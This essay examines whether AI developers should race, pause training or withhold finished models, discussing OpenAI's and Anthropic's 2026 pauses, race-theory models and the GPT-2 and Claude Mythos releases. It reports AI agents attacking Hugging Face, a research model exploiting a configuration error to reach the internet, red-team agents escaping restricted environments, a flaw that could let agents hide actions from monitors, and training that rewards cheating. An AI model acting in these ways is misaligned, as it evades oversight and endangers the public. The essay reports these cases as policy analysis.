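Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and suggest refinements such as imprecise information, enmity that varies between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The lack of time matters most here, because a real leader could stop for six months to do safety research, while a leader in the model can only choose how many precautions to take. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their choices are and cannot make agreements. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and a company that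 underestimates it would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts.

An experiment with human players supports one part of the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. The participants were playing a game, not running AI companies, but the result is a reason to doubt that pushing a rival further behind will make it more careful.

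### Would anyone spend the lead?

Anthropic accepts that close races are dangerous. It argues in *2028* that if Chinese developers catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It wants the United States to secure a 12-to-24-month lead by closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

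But no single company has a lead as large as the country's. In the model, a developer's safety depends on its distance from its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rivals are American and at most a few months behind, so it can't use seven months of America's lead for safety research unless they slow down too. The second step of Amodei's plan is therefore coordination among companies in democratic countries. Some of that coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles.

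Racing may also reduce safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it could safely handle a more capable system than the one it has built. Safety research raises the level of capability it can handle, and ordinary AI research raises the level it has built. A developer that hurries spends less time at each level, so it learns less about making systems of that level safe before moving on. Amodei's point that researchers can learn a lot from today's models is a reason to have strong models to study, but it doesn't justify replacing them quickly.

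Another question is how large a lead is enough. Amodei wrote in September that the lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington what lead would let the United States feel comfortable, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from US policy that the implicit answer is always a larger lead.

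Qian attributes this to anxiety, which measurements of AI models do little to calm. One worry is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, despite fears that Chinese researchers are going home.

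Amodei sees the United States' lead in AI as room to slow down, while David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that because the country is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think like Sacks could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. So far the United States has had a lead for years and has rarely used it to slow down, with Anthropic's training delay among the few examples.

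### Does the leader pull its rivals along?

If American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, racing helps the rival it is supposed to hold off. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind. The developers distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have proved, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price.

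The article estimates that distillation erases about half of the lead America would otherwise have. American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. They appear to be six or seven months ahead, and distillation alone may account for the difference. The author suspects the true lead is about two months longer, since American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly.

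If this is right, a slowdown would set the United States back less than people assume, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. A cut in American computing power would also be less harmful than it sounds. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months of it. But the estimate of how much distillation helps is based on little evidence and may already be out of date. Anthropic reports early signs that new defences have cut the data lost to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

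When accused of speeding up the race, Anthropic's leaders also argue that they make it safer. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He says it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

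The clearest public evidence for this comes from September, when Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, work inside Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The White House accord later that month called for similar steps across the industry.

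This evidence has weaknesses. thezvi welcomed the promise but reported that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had described, partly to protect intellectual property. He also worried that some candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turned down. And if the industry's best safety practices are inadequate, as thezvi believes, it is not enough for companies to copy them from each other.

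Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This suggests that Anthropic could stay slightly behind, keeping some of its influence while accelerating the field less. Amodei thinks that Anthropic's record supports the present strategy, and says that the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But nobody has measured how much Anthropic has improved safety at other companies or how much it has accelerated the field, and the strategy is justified only if the safety benefit outweighs the acceleration.

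Competition is only part of the pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides that pressure into three parts: companies give less weight to the future, they don't bear the full cost of a disaster that hits everyone, and they want to beat their rivals. A careful company that won outright would no longer have rivals to beat, but it would still be under the other two pressures.

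### If someone else would do it anyway

Even if a company's absence would change nothing, taking part might still be wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, reasoning that someone else would otherwise do the work.

Glover separates this excuse from a similar one, that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. He tests the second excuse by imagining a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes just one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a proportionate part of the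 total harm, even though nobody could feel that part on its own.

The same reasoning applies to the pace of AI. Suppose ten companies each bring dangerous systems forward by three weeks. Each could truthfully say that three weeks hardly matters, but together they have taken away about seven months that everyone else could have used to prepare.

The scientist's excuse is harder to dismiss. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, and he accepted that refusing a job may achieve nothing if a replacement would do the same work equally well. He contrasted this with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that people must not let evil come into the world through them, even if it comes anyway. Glover doubted that avoiding personal involvement in evil could matter more than what happens to other people. Solzhenitsyn's view implies that people should refuse to build dangerous AI, however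 many others are willing to build it.

Anthropic can't really use the scientist's excuse that someone else would have taken its place, because its strategy assumes that its presence makes a large difference. The company might change how others build AI without changing how fast they build it, but Amodei himself says that leading changes both. Anthropic therefore has to show that it does more good than harm, which is much harder than showing that it was replaceable.

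### The two governments

American chip controls raise the lead but may also raise enmity, so if safety equals lead divided by enmity, they may not improve it. If the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.15 while enmity grows from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.2. How much the controls achieve therefore depends partly on how China reacts to them.

Global Times, a Chinese newspaper owned by the Communist Party's main daily, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)). It objected in particular to bans on selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights (ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026)). It also argued that excluding China would make people more likely to lose control of AI. China's Foreign Ministry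 accused Amodei of fearmongering (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026)).

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in Global Times, pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it (Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*). The two aims are compatible if a large lead gives China a reason to negotiate, as Anthropic believes it does. But a large lead could also give China a reason to take more risks to catch up, and there is little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

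Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger. China Daily, another state newspaper, accused the American companies of trying to slow China's advance but also called for the two countries to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on the forum LessWrong, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

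An essay does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and its officials have other fears about AI. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, the Associated Press reported. A government with that worry might want tighter control over AI companies without wanting them to slow down.

Trump has described the race in all-or-nothing terms, rejecting calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At the November 19 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to control or stifle the technology. He also called AI "almost completely good", but said its bad elements needed very careful management (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit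 in China* (2026)). After the summit he sounded more flexible, telling Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

Xi publicly says that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Sharing is obviously in the interest of the country that is behind, while the leader has an interest in resisting outside rules.

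The two presidents reportedly reached one understanding in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but sets no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how it would check that the other complies (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

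Xi and President Biden set a precedent in 2024 when they agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern how armies use AI, so neither would slow the training of more capable models. Bessent said that the competition would continue and that the United States "must stay ahead".

### Deterrence or trust

Two strategic analyses reject an all-out race between countries but disagree about the alternative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, relies on deterrence. It argues that if one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them, or lose control and endanger everyone. They would therefore sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing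 data centres. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think a country has little reason to race if it knows its project would not survive. They still want the United States to compete in chips and in ordinary uses of AI, and to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

Deterrence of this kind depends on rivals noticing the danger in time. Satellites can spot a missile silo, but a data centre where a model is rapidly improving its successor looks like any other from outside. Countries might also misjudge which projects are close enough to superintelligence to justify an attack, and attacking a data centre could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent.

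In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) favour cooperation. They assume, as supporters of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They conclude that racing would increase the danger of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. A country that believes superintelligence would be decisive should expect its rival to believe so too, and to act desperately when it is about to lose.

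They also dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it can rely on the other to do the same. Which of the two applies depends on the level of risk. Suppose each country values winning at 1 and slower, shared development at 0.8, and racing ends in a disaster worth 0 with probability d. Breaking a working agreement is then worth 1 − d. If d is 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers, cheating is worth 0.95 and the agreement is likely to collapse. If d is 25%, the AI safety leaders' estimate, cheating is worth only 0.75, so both countries should prefer to keep the agreement.

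Newer models give similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race while facing a shared danger. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but they do not when it is high. The "someone worse" argument is therefore weakest for people who most fear AI itself, and strongest for those who fear China but think the technology is fairly safe.

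Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slowdown. *Racing to the Precipice* found that ignorance is safest, but its model gives teams no way to cooperate. When two sides are trying to keep an agreement, each needs to see what the other is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models part of this problem by assuming that a company's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. It also assumes that these capabilities create no risk until then. The Hugging Face attack contradicts that assumption, because the main model involved was unreleased.

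In a trust dilemma, each government still has a reason to race if it expects the other to. Neither Washington nor Beijing can currently see what the other country's companies are training, and the understanding reached in Shenzhen doesn't change that.

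## Should a developer pause on its own?

A company can stop its own training runs without waiting for the US and Chinese governments to agree, but the best-known call for a pause asked all AI developers to stop together. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that every key developer joined, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. No leading developer paused, and Musk founded his own AI company the same year.

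Amodei thinks the letter came too early, because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI began to speed up AI research sharply that summer and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally badly behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

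This explains well why alignment experiments had to wait, but a pause has other uses. In 2023 governments could have spent six months writing rules, and companies could have spent them protecting their model weights from thieves. Neither job needed a model capable of deception. The argument can also justify postponing a pause forever, since next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. Amodei's case for slowing down now is stronger because developers have a long list of known faults to repair.

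### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also stopped models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case.

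OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments, test them by attacking them, and monitor more of what its models did. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem. It estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while OpenAI gathered more evidence about how its models behaved.

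A month later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on September 20 and resumed both on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before training resumed.

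Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. Small-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In recent months, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few employees can access. It is also reviewing its training tasks and data.

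Anthropic waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research, though not for safety and security work. Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* took the difference as a sign that Anthropic is under pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

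Both companies say they lost something by pausing, but neither has published a figure. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, the Associated Press reported, but that is weak evidence that investors didn't mind it. Tech Trenches pointed out that the stock was joining major indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it.

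There is little sign that rivals slowed in response. In September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's call for pacing, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. OpenAI's second pause began eight days after that call, but OpenAI attributed it to the research model's escape. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with Meta's acceleration. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, the month Anthropic had planned to start its training run. Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

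### How six weeks became three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's postponement of the run would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), about a twentieth of the length of the postponement.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic kept doing research. Its researchers can spend the six weeks testing ideas in small experiments, cleaning data and improving existing models. The big training run can then use what they learned, so the finished model should be somewhat better than the one they would have started training in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

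The group expects the 14-day wait to delay automation more than postponing a single training run would. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait would have a larger effect because it recurs with each model that advances the frontier and interrupts the process by which each new model helps build the next. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

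The estimate of two to three days is a forecast from a model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out how much safer the company is when they do. If Anthropic's engineers use the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that gain is the same whether the capabilities arrive three days later or thirty. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that the delay slows AI down much, but it doesn't show that the delay is useless.

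It also means that the delay does the public very little harm. If any cures from AI also arrived two and a half days late, about 0.005% of the world's population would die as a result, on the earlier assumption that AI could prevent every death. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 20,000. A critic cannot consistently say both that the delay changes almost nothing and that it deprives patients of years of progress.

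### Letting rivals overtake

Anthropic could still fall behind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley explained why a worried company might refuse to stop. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds superintelligence first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely, even though the company considers its own work very dangerous.

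A short pause is a different bet, because the company stays in the race. Let w be its chance of finishing first and d the difference between its safety and its rivals', here 0.2. A pause lowers w by y but raises the company's own chance of success by x. Comparing the overall chance of a good outcome with and without the pause gives a simple test. The pause helps when

(w − y) × x > y × d.

The left side is the extra safety, which only matters if the company still finishes first. The right side is the harm from making a less careful winner more likely. If the pause lowers w from 40% to 35%, the company has to make its own system about 3 percentage points safer to offset that harm. If the company stops for good, w falls to zero, so the left side is also zero and the overall chance of a good outcome drops by 8 percentage points.

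Nobody knows these numbers, but the test shows which beliefs matter. If a company considers its rivals equally careful, its d is zero, so even a small safety gain justifies a pause, although the company may lose money. Fear of losing to someone worse is a reason to keep going only if a developer is confident it is better than the others. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's character makes no difference to safety, which would also put d at zero.

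A pause is more worthwhile if the company shares what it learns. In the same example, a pause that did nothing for the company's own safety would still be worthwhile if its findings made every rival's system about 1.5 points safer. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the software's maintainers. One was in Brotli, a compression tool used in popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Fixing that flaw also protects other companies that use the tool.

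The limited evidence suggests that a leading developer can pause briefly without falling far in the rankings. OpenAI paused for about 25 days in total between August and October, and its GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked a close second on Artificial Analysis' index in mid-November. The model might have ranked first without the pauses, and OpenAI's largest training run was on hold for longer. Still, a company that can stay that close to first after losing nearly a month has some time to stop and fix problems.

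A developer would find it much harder to survive a pause of years. Lifland and colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any company's lead or even America's lead over China. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China, then resume slowly if talks fail. A single company can't carry out that plan. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level is developed anywhere in a country or the world. By that definition, Anthropic's pause would not slow the frontier if Google reached the same level on the day Anthropic would have.

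### Accumulated chips and ideas

Another common objection is that progress jumps when a pause ends. During a pause, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so developers can then put much more into their next model than they put into the last. People in the field call this build-up an "overhang".

Suppose the resources behind a company's best model, counting both computing power and better methods, double every six months. Without a pause, the company builds a model with twice the resources after six months and one with four times the resources after a year. If it skips the first model but keeps accumulating chips and ideas, it can still build the second on schedule, so the pause replaces two moderate steps with one large one. Its safety researchers also lose the chance to study the first model, which is a serious loss if Amodei is right that they learn most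 from real systems.

The objection applies to Anthropic's delay because the company's research continues, and the estimate of two to three days suggests that it will make up most of the lost time. The objection is weaker if a developer learns mainly by training large models, because the developer cannot learn from runs it has not done. It is uncertain how much progress depends on large runs, and AI that can do research on its own would make ideas accumulate faster during a pause.

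Developers can reduce the jump by resuming gradually. After its August pause, OpenAI went back to smaller training runs and evaluations before attempting the largest run. In the example, the company would build the twofold model first, study it, and only then use the rest of its resources. This takes self-control, because by then the company is behind schedule and its rivals have moved ahead. Stopping research as well as training would prevent more of the build-up, but it would hurt the company far more and leave safety researchers with less to work on.

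### What the time is good for

In June, Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarised one argument that opponents make against a pause: people learn to defend against misuse through hands-on experience, so a halt to AI research leaves everyone less safe. This is a fair objection to stopping all work on AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic both exempted safety work. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences, and it made good use of the pause in its most dangerous training by finding routes to the internet that it had not known about.

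It is less clear whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI had already spent two weeks in August tightening its security, and a model still got onto the internet in September. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but the reviewers had not verified this.

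Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how severe each issue was, because one flaw that let a thief copy a model's weights would matter more than thousands of outdated software packages. It is also hard to tell how much of this work required a delay, since a company with Anthropic's money could have assigned more engineers to security without postponing anything. The best argument for the delay is that the next model's weights will be a more valuable target than the current ones, so the security to protect them should be ready before the model exists.

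Alignment is harder to improve on a schedule than network security. An engineer can test whether a patch fixes a vulnerability, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will behave well in situations its developers haven't thought of. Six weeks may be enough time to remove training tasks that reward cheating, but probably not to learn whether removing them solved the problem.

A second suspicion is that the company gave nothing up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Tech Trenches is sceptical about the delay but accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something, because the company had already told investors in its October filing that it had put off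 pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement to investors carries legal risk, which makes the filing better evidence than the essay, though it does not show what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November.

A pause can also serve as an example or a trial run. Lifland welcomed the 14-day wait partly because it lets a company practise a method that could later apply to everyone. Anthropic will have to decide which research counts as safety work and which makes models more capable, and lawmakers would have to make the same distinction in a pause for all developers. If Anthropic publishes how it made that distinction and where it failed, the lessons may be more useful than the delay itself.

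### What companies had promised

Companies had promised to stop under certain conditions long before these pauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the right protections are in place. The details vary by company, including which activity would stop.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ranks models by danger and requires stronger protections at each level. In the 2025 version, the third level covered models that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put the required protections in place immediately, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone its release. In February 2025 its safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be that dangerous. Rivals were about to launch their own models and Amodei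 was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round, but he ordered more tests, a decision he called painful. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was weaker than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, goes further in one respect. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The August pause was an early test of this promise. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and Altman said the pause followed from the company's commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety, as EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported. OpenAI deserves credit for acting on preliminary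 evidence, although the Hugging Face attack had already given it a strong reason to act.

On September 28, three days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments engineers make that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and admits that equally rigorous arguments will be hard to make for AI.

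The table compares the main promises with what has happened since.

| Promise | Condition for acting | Test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, as of 2025 | A model is dangerous and the required protections are missing | Slight delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A model in development reaches the Critical level | Training pause in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's slowdown pledge, June 2026 | Every rival slows down too | None |
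| Amodei's promise to stop, November 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely | None |
| OpenAI's promise on superintelligence, November 2026 | Building it would mean surrendering human control | None |

The promises companies have acted on concern specific dangers that staff can test for, such as biological weapons or hacking. The later promises concern much larger dangers and have much vaguer conditions. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. OpenAI suggests judging progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but has not said at what score a developer should stop. thezvi complained that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice and stop if he is wrong.

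### When to believe a promise to stop

Keeping a promise to stop costs a company part of its lead. Call that cost C. Breaking the promise costs it customers, staff and perhaps lawsuits, a loss L, but only if people find out, which happens with probability q. A company that cares only about its own interests will keep its word when

q × L > C.

If stopping would cost a developer $10 billion and being caught breaking a promise to stop would cost it $20 billion, it has a financial reason to keep the promise only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. Its leaders may keep the promise because they think it right, but outsiders can't safely assume they will.

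All three quantities move in the wrong direction as AI becomes more powerful. The lead becomes more valuable, so C rises. More of the important work happens inside the company, where q is low. L may also shrink, because a company that is about to build superintelligence has less reason to worry about its reputation next year. If a company kept a promise that delayed it by one week in 2025, that is therefore limited evidence of what it would do when stopping might make it lose the race.

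Anthropic's June pledge deals with the first of these problems. A company that slows down only when all its rivals do gives up little of its lead, so it has little reason to cheat. Tech Trenches said Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge, since at least one rival would always refuse. That is too dismissive if several companies make the same offer, because each would be waiting only for proof that the others would go along. Without such proof the pledge does nothing, and for now OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards other developers follow.

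Anthropic's current delay does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic decides when to end it. The company says it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a test for whether that progress is sufficient. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Anthropic could make its promise easier to believe by publishing the conditions for starting the January run and letting its embedded evaluators report whether it met them.

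## Should a developer withhold a finished system?

Unlike a pause in training, withholding a finished model leaves the company with a new system that could be misused. The company must decide whether to give chosen users access or keep the model internal. The main argument for withholding is that defenders get time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar model. The value of this head start depends on how long the capability stays scarce and how fast defenders make repairs.

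### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

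In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release. The table gives the size of each version in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Release | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 24% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 52% |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let selected research institutions study the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. There was some reason to fear a wave of fake news. In August, OpenAI reported that Cornell University researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. But the wave did not happen, and in November OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

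Other groups soon built models similar to GPT-2, whose larger versions OpenAI had kept private. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built one called GROVER and at first kept its large versions private too. Then in August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size copy of GPT-2, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI still finished its staged release to give future developers a complete test case.

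Some researchers dismissed the staged release as a publicity stunt. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes a better criticism from the engineer Chip Huyen, who said that a staged release achieved little when others could copy the work so easily, though it might set a useful precedent. The students' copy also helps to explain why nobody found much misuse. If OpenAI's caution had been preventing a surge of fake news, the surge should have started in August, when anyone could download that copy. GPT-2 probably wasn't useful enough for propagandists to bother with.

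It was also unclear how defenders should use the extra time. Researchers worked on tools for detecting machine-written text, but an update can't fix readers' gullibility as it can a software flaw. For the next seven years, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic again withheld a model on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks on them. One flaw it found was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had one by morning.

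The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could find flaws but rarely exploit them. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained the new model specifically to exploit flaws; the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company worried most about the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete attack.

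British government testers confirmed much of this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model an improvement on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. The testers also found that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported.

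Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, according to its *Project Glasswing*.

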